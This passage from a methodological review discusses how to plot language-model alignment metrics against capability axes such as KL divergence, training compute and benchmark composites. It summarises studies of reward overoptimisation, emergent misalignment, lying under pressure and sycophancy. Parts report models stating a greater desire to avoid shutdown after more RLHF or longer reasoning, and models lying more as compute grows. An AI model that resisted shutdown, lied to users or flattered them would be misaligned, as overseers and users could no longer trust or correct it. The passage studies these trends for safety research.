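where R is the gain in gold score and α and β are fitted constants. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

Within one method, KL worked well as an axis. Gold scores for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the gold score still depended only on the KL reached, so the penalty acted like stopping early. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so in a single run √KL is nearly proportional to steps, and plotting against either gives a curve of much the same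 shape.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much two methods have optimised a model. Some changes raise KL without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score brought the two methods' curves closer together, though reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak.

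A later result explains the square root. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) assumes that the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the starting model chooses without regard to reward. It proves that a model at KL divergence K gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 on average, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), so doubling the maximum gain takes four times the KL.

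Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit that KL doesn't affect. If the reward model was trained on M comparisons, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow 5.4σ. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law combining the two limits explained 97% to 99% of the variation in reward. Two models at the same KL can therefore differ in reward because one developer collected more preference data. A plot against KL should report the number of comparisons used.

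### Whether KL lines up different kinds of training

*RL's Razor* (2025) plots forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task, against KL on the new task. On a simple image task, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning runs fell on the same curve. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

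The result is less certain for language models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one training dataset, higher KL divergence correlated with more forgetting, but on another the correlation was often negative. Each correlation is based on only six fine-tuned models, so these findings cast doubt on the result but don't refute it.

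*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) has the closest thing to an alignment scaling plot on this axis. It fine-tuned models on school mathematics with settings that ranged from gentle to aggressive. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL divergence from the starting model grew. All the models learned the same harmless task, so the trend may not hold for training that targets safety, where a large KL divergence could mean a large improvement.

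KL guarantees an upper limit on change. *TMS* (2026) proves that if a score always lies between 0 and 1, fine-tuning can't change its average by more than the average of √(2KL) over the test prompts. The standard inequality for such scores gives a limit half as large, √(KL/2). In the refusal example, this tighter limit is 51 percentage points and the actual change is 40. But KL adds up over the tokens of a response. At 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token response has a divergence of 2 nats and the tighter limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. A very small KL on the test prompts is good evidence that behaviour has hardly changed, but we can't tell much from a large KL about how it has changed.

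### Varying model size and reinforcement learning together

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) varied both model size and the amount of post-training. They used language models to write multiple-choice questions about behaviour, then tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters at several points during reinforcement learning from human feedback, up to 1,000 steps.

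Larger models were more sycophantic, and the number of reinforcement-learning steps made little difference. If sycophancy were plotted against a base-model axis, the versions of each model would nearly coincide, and a curve through the sizes would describe them well. But more reinforcement learning made models state stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. For those behaviours, the versions of each model would spread out vertically, and a curve fitted only to finished assistants would mix the effects of size and post-training. Telling these cases apart requires varying both model size and the number of reinforcement-learning steps, as the grid does.

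### When misalignment appears during narrow fine-tuning

*Emergent misalignment* is a change in behaviour well outside the subject of the fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained only to write insecure code may start to give violent or power-seeking answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tracked it during fine-tuning in 12 open-weight models, with two runs for most. They fine-tuned each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, then had another model score each version's completions of 240 unfinished sentences from 0 to 10. Their alignment metric is the difference between the two versions' scores, which removes the effect of fine-tuning on code in general.

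In seven runs, the gap was significant by the end of training. For each of these runs, the table gives the last checkpoint where the gap was not significant and how much of the insecure-coding task the model had learned by then.

| Model and run | Last checkpoint without a significant gap (of 40 steps) | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100.0% |
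| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment became detectable. The misalignment may have begun somewhat earlier, since a gap can exist before it is statistically significant.

In the second DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned the whole task by step 8 and became misaligned afterwards. The misalignment appears over the remaining 32 steps on a step axis, but would be a nearly vertical line at 100% on a task-score axis. Only the step axis shows when the change happened, though "step 8" doesn't apply even to Qwen3-235B, where the two runs differ by 12 steps.

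Step counts aren't comparable across fine-tuning runs, partly because learning rates differ. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate and kept 97.7% of the task performance, while the alignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. The two versions would therefore be close together on a task-performance axis despite their large difference in alignment.

The training data also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, and the misalignment appeared when they had learned, on average, only 39% of the task. The alignment questions concern harm and safety, which medical advice involves more directly than code does. The choice of metric also changed the curve, even with code. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA fell roughly in step with task learning, with an average correlation of 0.62, while the correlation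 for the alignment score was only 0.07.

Across 13 models, including GPT-4o, the size of the gap correlated with parameter count at 0.67, which is weak evidence for a smooth trend. Only two open-weight models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, were misaligned in both runs, and Schreiber and Goldstein say that the largest models may be driving the correlation. GPT-4o's parameter count is also an outside estimate, of 200 billion. Models of equal size differed widely. The gap averaged 3.74 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.82 for its base model, while it averaged 1.5 for one Llama model with 70 billion parameters and about zero for another. A threshold above 100 billion parameters would fit the results about as well as a line.

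### The same capability with different behaviour

The timing of training data can matter even before post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. Some runs included synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure, and others included documents in which they behave badly. Depending on the run, these documents appeared throughout training, only in the last 50 billion tokens ("midtraining"), or in an extra stage of a billion tokens at the end. They measured alignment by how often a model chose the misaligned action from two options in a written scenario.

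| Documents added | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices after post-training | Average benchmark score after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 49% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 45% |
| Good behaviour, midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% | 47% |
| Good behaviour, extra stage | 0.9% | 15.2% | 47% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 46% |
| Bad behaviour, midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% | 48% |
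| Bad behaviour, extra stage | 73.5% | 45.7% | 49% |

The seven models used the same amount of pretraining compute to within about 1%, but as base models they chose the misaligned action from 0.9% to 73.5% of the time, so no function of compute could fit those points. After identical post-training, the rates still ranged from 13.2% to 45.7%, while average benchmark scores differed by at most 4 points.

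Post-training also reversed the order of two models, so ranking only the base models would have given the wrong order for the assistants. The base model trained throughout on documents showing bad behaviour was worse than the one with no added documents, but after post-training it was better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to undesirable behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

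Runs with documents throughout training used about ten times as many synthetic tokens as runs that added them later, which complicates the comparison of stages. Quantity can't explain why late insertion had the larger effect on base models, since those runs used fewer tokens, but it may help explain why the runs with documents about good behaviour throughout did best after post-training. Each result also comes from one training run. Tice and colleagues wrote the documents about the same scenarios as the test questions, although the base models showed a similar pattern on a second set of questions with no matching documents.

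### Comparing models at a similar change in capability

Fine-tuning can damage a model's abilities, and a damaged model may give false answers that look like misalignment. Researchers can check for this by comparing models whose capability changed by about the same amount. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, using eight open-weight models and 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with harmless answers.

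The alignment metric divides the rise in a misbehaviour's rate by the largest possible rise. If fine-tuning takes the rate from 20% to 60%, the metric is 0.5, because the rate has risen 40 percentage points out of a possible 80. The capability score averages scores on science questions, school mathematics and instruction-following.

For hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, where lost knowledge could be mistaken for misbehaviour, the average shift was 0.261 after harmful training and −0.023 in the controls. Capability fell by 1.36 points after harmful training and rose by 0.14 in the controls. That 1.5-point difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap in the shifts, especially as they correlated only weakly with the change in capability (−0.27 for hallucination and closer to zero for the rest). Ministral-3-14B may be an exception. It had the largest overall shift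 of the eight models and also lost 6.7 points of capability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost competence.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with model size, which seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein. But Domingues and colleagues tested models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so they could not have seen a threshold above that range. The conflict is greater for medical data, where Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.90 with size. The two groups also tested different models and used different measures, and Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once.

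One of their models, Qwen3.8-27B, had an average shift of only 0.001, perhaps because the fine-tuning method was applied to attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. It went through the same procedure as the other models, so a plot against steps would make it look unusually robust. Reporting its KL from the starting model would show whether fine-tuning changed the model without making it misaligned or barely changed it at all.

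In another experiment, behaviour changed drastically with no sign of lost capability. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) added an irrelevant cue, such as the word "Excellent", to 20 harmful prompts and had a model answer them. These first answers were all safe. They trained the model to give the same answers without the cue, then repeated the process with the updated model. Over the rounds, Qwen3 14B's compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%, while its performance on mathematics and instruction-following held up. The 97% is from the round where misalignment peaked, so compliance would not necessarily stay that high with further training.

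On a benchmark axis, those rounds would form a nearly vertical line. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that the effect was more severe in larger ones. But in Domingues and colleagues' experiments, the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models had similar shifts of 0.236 and 0.197. Whether size makes a model easier to corrupt seems to depend on the kind of training, so a size trend found with one method may not hold for another.

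### Reasoning effort

A reasoning model can also become more capable without further training. It often solves more problems when given more tokens to think with, so the same weights can occupy a range of positions on a benchmark axis.

In a July 2026 note, METR describes an agent's score as a function s(x) of expenditure x, which can be money, tokens or time. Most evaluations report the score at one fixed x. That is enough if the curve flattens early, but if it keeps rising, the score depends on the chosen budget, and METR recommends a measure that accounts for the returns to extra expenditure. Some evaluators instead raise the budget until the score stops improving, which works only if the score eventually levels off.

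Both coordinates of a point on an alignment plot must be measured at the same reasoning effort. Suppose a model solves 50% of benchmark tasks and is sycophantic 20% of the time at low effort, and that these rates are 70% and 12% at high effort. Combining a published high-effort benchmark score with a low-effort sycophancy result would put the model at 70% and 20%, which doesn't match its behavior at either setting.

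METR also distinguishes scores taken partway through one long run from scores of separate runs with different budgets. The two kinds of score are comparable only if the agent's work so far doesn't depend on how much budget it expects to have left. An agent that expects to work for a week may spend the first day on preparation and score poorly at the end of it, while an agent with one day would start on the task itself right away. Separate runs, in which the agent knows its budget, avoid this. Pretraining checkpoints have the same problem when the learning-rate schedule assumes a longer run.

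There is some direct evidence that an alignment metric can change with reasoning effort. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which ran older inverse-scaling tests on reasoning models, also asked models about being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own survival when it reasoned for longer. The weights were the same, so differences in training can't explain the change. But these were stated preferences, and longer reasoning may bring out a view that a short answer omits without making the model more likely to act on it.

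Varying effort is a good way to test whether a behaviour depends on how much a model thinks before it answers, but it is a poor substitute for testing a more capable model. A newer model has usually had different training data and post-training, and the experiments of Tice and colleagues show how much these differences can matter at equal capability. Raising an older model's effort may also not be enough to match a newer model's scores, since METR notes that new models sometimes reach results that an earlier model could hardly have achieved however much was spent.

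Where the ranges overlap, a researcher can raise the older model's budget until it matches the newer model's benchmark score, then compare the two models' sycophancy rates at those settings. If the rates differ by more than the measurement error, the models need separate curves on that axis.

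## Comparisons of released models by compute and by benchmark score

Surveying released models costs far less than training new ones, and a survey can cover dozens of models from many developers. But released models differ in size, data, post-training and release date at the same time. A survey can therefore show that more capable models are more sycophantic without showing why, and the choice of axis affects which of these differences contribute to the trend.

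### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They tested 27 base models and 26 chat models, all with open weights, and analysed the two groups separately:

1. They scored every model on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag.
2. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate.
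3. They found the first principal component and used each model's value on it as its capability score.
4. They scored the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer.
5. They computed Spearman's rank correlation between the capability scores and the safety scores.

The first component captured 78.3% of the variation in capability results among base models and 70.8% among chat models, so the axis leaves out nearly 30% of the variation among chat models.

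Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models. Suppose five models, from least to most capable, have safety ranks of 5, 3, 4, 2 and 1, where 5 is the safest. The squared differences between each model's two ranks add up to 38, and the correlation is

1 − (6 × 38) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1)) = −0.9

The rank correlation doesn't depend on the units of capability, because stretching or bending the axis leaves the order of the models unchanged. But it doesn't measure how steep the trend is or whether it has a threshold. If safety rose only from 50% to 51% across all the models, the correlation would still be 1 as long as each more capable model was safer than the last.

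Ren and colleagues then repeated the last step with training compute in place of the capability score. They could find or estimate compute for 21 of the 26 chat models, often using 6ND. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Better replies in conversation, as judged by a language model | 0.79 | 0.80 |
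| Chatbot Arena | More wins in blind votes by users | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| TruthfulQA-MC1 | Fewer popular misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Discrim-Eval | Smaller differences in decisions by age, gender and race | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Less stereotyping | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Fewer successful attacks | −0.31 | −0.15 |
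| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Ren and colleagues judge what counts as a high correlation by noting that the capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.68 on average. A fairer comparison is the correlation between those benchmarks and the composite, which is typically about √0.708 = 0.84 because the first component explains 70.8% of the variation. MT-Bench's correlation of 0.79 is close to that of an ordinary capability benchmark, while Chatbot Arena's is clearly further away.

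The two columns mostly agree because capability and compute rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97 among base models. This survey therefore can't show whether sycophancy follows compute or capability. Larger differences between the columns, as for CrowS-Pairs, may come partly from the five models missing from the compute column.

Small samples also make the individual correlations imprecise. If the 26 models were independent, a correlation of −0.67 would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.85 to −0.34, and one of 0.29 would have an interval of about −0.1 to 0.6. The real uncertainty is larger because the models aren't independent. Eight of them are sizes of Qwen1.5, so a quirk of Alibaba's post-training could affect almost a third of the points.

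The sycophancy result is still fairly convincing. The correlation was −0.66 among base models too, so chat training doesn't seem to have created the trend. Perez and colleagues had also already found more sycophancy in larger models from a different developer. However, all of these models are weak by current standards.

Ren and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark mostly measures capability. This is plausible for ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise moral norms. But the correlation would also be high if capability made models safer, or if developers with larger compute budgets also did more safety training. A low correlation is also ambiguous, because a very noisy benchmark correlates with nothing. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show a benchmark is good.

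### Accuracy and honesty on a compute axis

TruthfulQA gives a low score both to a model that doesn't know the truth and to one that knows it but says something else. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated the two cases. Each of their 1,500 test items gives the model a reason to misstate a fact, for example by asking it to write a press statement for a company that would benefit. They also asked about the same fact neutrally, three times, to establish what the model believed. For yes-or-no facts, they added two indirect questions to check that the belief was consistent.

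Accuracy measures whether the model's beliefs match the truth. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, and the honesty score is the share of items without a lie. Evasive replies and items on which the model had no consistent belief therefore count toward the honesty score.

Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to score higher on accuracy (correlation of 0.87) and lower on honesty (−0.60).

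It is less certain whether these models actually lied more, because a model can't lie about something it has no belief about. The Qwen2.5 results show how much this matters. The last column gives lies as a fraction of lies plus honest answers.

| Qwen2.5 size | Lies | Honest answers | Neither | Lies among clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 15.4% | 15.9% | 68.7% | 49% |
| 3 billion | 33.8% | 30.7% | 35.5% | 52% |
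| 14 billion | 47.7% | 26.5% | 25.8% | 64% |
| 72 billion | 49.2% | 23.2% | 27.6% | 68% |

The lie rate more than triples with size, but among clear cases it rises only from 49% to 68%. Most of the increase from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters comes from models forming beliefs and stating answers clearly. The last column is an imperfect correction because it also drops items on which a model had a belief but evaded the question.

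Ren, Agarwal and colleagues made a similar check across all the model families. When they left out items on which a model had no consistent belief, the negative correlation between compute and honesty weakened. When they also counted a model as honest only if it told no lies in ten attempts, the correlation disappeared. These results are good evidence that compute doesn't improve honesty, but whether it appears to make honesty worse depends on the scoring rule.

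Although compute correlates strongly with accuracy, models trained with similar compute can differ widely in accuracy. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion took about 8.4 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain, but their accuracy was 40.6% and 62.0%.

The honesty trend also differs between families. The lie rate rises steadily with model size in Llama 2, from 21.5% to 26.7%, but in Llama 3.1 it rises from 23.5% at 8 billion parameters to 43.5% at 70 billion, then falls to 28.0% at 405 billion. Models with similar knowledge can also have very different lie rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o had accuracies of 82.2% and 78.6%, but lie rates of 26.6% and 44.5%. Post-training is the most likely reason, and neither compute nor a capability score accounts for it.

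### Putting model families on one compute axis

Ruan and colleagues proposed a way to combine families without ignoring their differences, and eventually applied it to about 100 models. They describe each model's capability by a short list of numbers S, taken from the principal components of eight benchmarks, and relate it to compute and to performance on a new task:

S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f

logit(performance) ≈ β · S + α

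The logit turns a score between 0 and 1 into an unbounded number, so a straight line in S becomes a sigmoid curve in performance. For each model family f, θ_f is how much capability the family gains each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, and ν_f is the intercept of its line. The weights β and the constant α are the same for all families, because Ruan and colleagues assume that families differ only in how efficiently they convert compute into capability.

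Three components accounted for about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores. The first resembles general ability, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflects programming. The straight-line fits within model families had R² above 0.9.

A sideways shift on a logarithmic compute axis can line up the families only if they share the same slope, θ_f. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI, estimates this slope for three families. On the paper's capability scale, ten times more compute added about 0.41 units in the original LLaMA, 0.46 in Llama 2 and 0.28 in Llama 3.1. Each estimate rests on only four models, and the paper cautions about the Llama 3.1 figure, so the true slopes may be closer together than these estimates.

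Ruan and colleagues solve this by estimating how much compute a reference family, Llama 2, would have needed to match each model. The resulting axis is in units of compute, but a model's position on it depends only on its benchmark scores. Suppose Llama 2's capability score is 0 at 10²² FLOP and rises by 2 for every tenfold increase in compute. A model from another family that used 10²³ FLOP and scored 4 would be placed at 10²⁴ "Llama 2 FLOP", because Llama 2 would have needed that much compute to score 4.

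This axis also has a problem when used for alignment, because the weights β come from a fit to the metric on the vertical axis. A model's horizontal position can therefore differ between a plot of programming ability and a plot of sycophancy. Three adjustable weights will also produce some apparent correlation even if capability and behaviour are unrelated. With random data, a fit with three inputs explains on average 3/(n − 1) of the variation among n models, which is 10% for 31 models and 33% for 10.

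Ruan and colleagues guarded against this by fitting their model to weaker models and testing the fit on stronger ones. A survey with too few models to do the same can use the first component alone, computed before looking at the alignment results. Every behaviour would then be plotted on the same axis.

### How the ECI puts models on one scale

The ECI solves a different problem, which is that no single set of benchmarks suits both old and new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits this equation to each score:

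score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. A steep slope means scores rise from low to high over a small range of capability.

The method can link models that never took the same test, as an example with all slopes equal to 1 shows. Model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model Y scores 88%, which puts Y two units above X. On a harder benchmark, Y scores 50% and model Z scores 73%, which puts Z one unit above Y and therefore three units above X.

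The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It estimated C, D and a together by least squares, with a small penalty on large values. The equation gives the same predicted scores if the same number is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is doubled and every slope a is halved. So the paper fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI later rescaled the result.

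#### What the single number leaves out

The method assumes that one number describes a model's capability. This works well for most benchmarks with scores for many models, but some developers' models deviate consistently from its predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

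Readers of an alignment plot could mistake this specialisation for a difference in behaviour. Suppose misbehaviour in programming tasks rises with programming ability. A model that is unusually good at programming would then appear, on a plot against ECI, to misbehave more than expected for its capability. A programming benchmark would be a better axis for that plot, at least where it isn't saturated.

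Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This follows from the chosen equation, which the data don't strongly support over others. When the paper replaced the equation's S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was about as good, with an R² of 0.868 instead of 0.864. A claim that misbehaviour accelerates with ECI should therefore be checked using both versions.

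#### How uncertain the scores are

The error bars in the paper show how much a model's estimated capability can change before the fit becomes 5% worse. They indicate which estimates the data constrain poorly, but they aren't 95% confidence intervals. The choice of benchmarks also adds uncertainty. Across 100 refits with randomly chosen benchmarks left out, the estimated progress of the best models ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year, with a median of 0.54.

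Some choices about benchmarks affect the scores even if no model changes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives it twice the weight. New benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet.

Errors on the horizontal axis also make a trend look flatter. If the true capabilities of the surveyed models have a standard deviation of 5 ECI points and the errors have a standard deviation of 2.5, the fitted slope will on average be 25 ÷ (25 + 6.25) = 80% of the true slope. If the survey covers only similar models, whose true capabilities have a standard deviation of 2.5, the fitted slope will on average be half the true slope. Errors in outsiders' estimates of training compute flatten a trend in the same way.

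### Training on the test task

A benchmark score can rise because a model has had more practice at the kind of question in the benchmark. *Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studies this effect in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The paper distinguishes such practice from cheating, since developers may legitimately add instructions and exam-style questions to pretraining data, or choose the data that gives the best benchmark results, without including any test questions.

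They compared models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices more often, by fitting

accuracy = chance + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and c is the level of log compute at which accuracy starts to exceed chance. The coefficient on N, θ, is therefore the average accuracy advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

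Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data before testing it. For MMLU, the practice data consisted of about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. The newer models' advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Fine-tuning only the older models gave them an advantage similar to the one the newer models had shown.

Changing the format of the questions had a similar effect. ARC and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation, and newer models had no significant advantage in that format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the answers as options to choose from, as MMLU does, newer models were well ahead. When they tested MMLU without listing the options, the newer models' advantage disappeared. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorised test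 questions can't easily explain the difference. Newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but they didn't necessarily know more.

Fine-tuning every model on the same task data also changed the rankings. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, three families that had looked very different, now followed similar trends against compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that earlier training on such data may be the main reason some families seem to get more capability from the same compute. If so, much of the variation in Ruan and colleagues' ν_f and θ_f reflects how much each family was trained for benchmarks.

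Extra training on benchmark questions moves a model to the right on a plot of alignment against benchmark score, without necessarily changing how it treats users. Suppose two model families are equally sycophantic at equal compute, and sycophancy rises with compute. If one family is trained more on benchmark questions, its models will need less compute to reach a given score. They will therefore be less sycophantic at that score, which would make their developer look better at alignment.

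Giving every model the same practice before testing can reduce this problem. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) applied this method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and rankings on different benchmarks agreed much better afterwards. The table of scores also became almost "rank one", meaning that one number per model and one per benchmark nearly reproduced it. This supports using a single capability axis if all the models are equally prepared.

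For an alignment plot, researchers should fine-tune a separate copy of each model for the capability score and run the alignment test on the released model, because fine-tuning can change sycophancy or honesty. The adjusted capability score then reflects what a model could do after a little preparation, so it is a good measure of underlying ability but a worse measure of what users can make the model do today.

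Suitable practice data don't exist for every benchmark. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces them with reinforcement learning at test time, which brought model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much closer together. The method still requires updating the model's weights, which outsiders usually can't do for closed models.

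### Contamination, saturation and shifting scales

*Contamination* occurs when information about a benchmark's actual questions affects training. *BAITBENCH* (2026) summarises several ways this can happen. Training and test questions may come from the same source, or the training data may contain near-copies of test questions that a search for identical text misses. Repeatedly testing versions of a model on the same questions can also tailor it to the benchmark, even if none of those questions are in the training data.

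Contamination of a capability benchmark moves a model's point on the plot to the right, while contamination of an alignment benchmark moves it up or down. Keeping some questions private makes both kinds of contamination easier to detect. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues withheld 500 of their 1,500 items for this purpose.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for signs that developers' favourite benchmarks give inflated scores. It estimated capability separately from benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported and from benchmarks they had not. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, about a fifth of what the best models gained in a year, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences that large. This is mildly reassuring about composite scores as a whole, but the test averages over all models, so it could miss one developer that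 trained heavily for benchmarks. Practice at multiple-choice questions could also raise both estimates and so go undetected.

Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some benchmarks itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad.

On a saturated benchmark, small differences in score near the top represent large differences in capability. In the ECI's equation, going from 97% to 98% takes about as much additional capability as going from 50% to 60%. But on a benchmark with 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error at 97% is about 1.1 percentage points, so chance alone could produce a one-point gap. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse, since they can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Plotting raw percentages squeezes the strongest models together, which makes a steady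 rise in misbehaviour look sudden at the right-hand edge.

Another weakness of composites based on principal components is that a model's score depends on the other models in the table. Suppose the average on a benchmark is 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. A model with 60% gets a rescaled score of 1. If the researcher adds stronger models and the average rises to 60%, the same model gets 0. Capability scores from two surveys therefore can't go on the same axis unless someone recomputes them together. Training compute doesn't have this problem, because it stays the same whatever other models are released.

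### When the alignment metric rewards capability

Some alignment metrics improve automatically when a model gets more answers right. Plotting one of them against a benchmark score is circular, since both axes partly measure the same thing.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, provides a clear example. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. For the confidence a model gives its chosen answer, this splits into two parts:

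Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

where c is the stated confidence and p is how often the model is right at that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. Consider a model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated.

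Ren and colleagues found that the correlation between chat models' accuracy and calibration on MMLU was 0.96 when calibration was measured by the Brier score, but only 0.20 when measured by the square root of the score's calibration term. A plot of the Brier score against capability would have shown a strong safety trend that mostly reflected accuracy.

A single benchmark can contain one metric that tends to rise with capability and another that tends to fall. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions that can't be answered from the text and others that have a clear answer. Safety scores on the ambiguous questions correlated with capability at −0.37, while scores on the clear ones correlated at 0.77 because those questions mainly test reading comprehension.

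Circularity can also make more capable models look less safe. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and Ren and colleagues counted correct answers against safety. More capable models know more about biology, so this scoring nearly guarantees the strongly negative correlation in the earlier table. The correlation still matters for assessing misuse, but it is not evidence that more capable models are more willing to help with an attack.

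Different studies may put the same benchmark on different axes. Ren and colleagues tested ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about what a text implies, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as safety benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses ANLI and a subset of GPQA to measure capability. Anyone plotting a safety metric against a published composite score needs to check which benchmarks the composite includes, and recompute it without any that the safety metric also uses.

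### Residualising on capability

One way to separate alignment from capability is *residualising*, which subtracts the part of an alignment metric that capability predicts. The researcher fits a line through all the models and keeps the difference between each model's actual and predicted values. If the line predicts 30% sycophancy at an ECI of 140 and a model with that score is sycophantic 22% of the time, its residual is −8 percentage points, meaning it is less sycophantic than is typical for models of similar capability.

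Residuals from a least-squares regression of behaviour on capability score are useful for comparing developers, because they adjust for differences in the capability of the developers' models. They can't show how behaviour changes with capability, because the regression makes their slope against that score exactly zero.

Nor does subtracting the trend remove only confounding. Suppose sycophancy M depends on capability S and on the amount of safety training T, and that developers give more capable models more safety training:

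M = k + βS + γT + noise

T = δS + e

where e is the safety training a model gets beyond what is usual for its capability. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

M = k + (β + γδ)S + γe + noise

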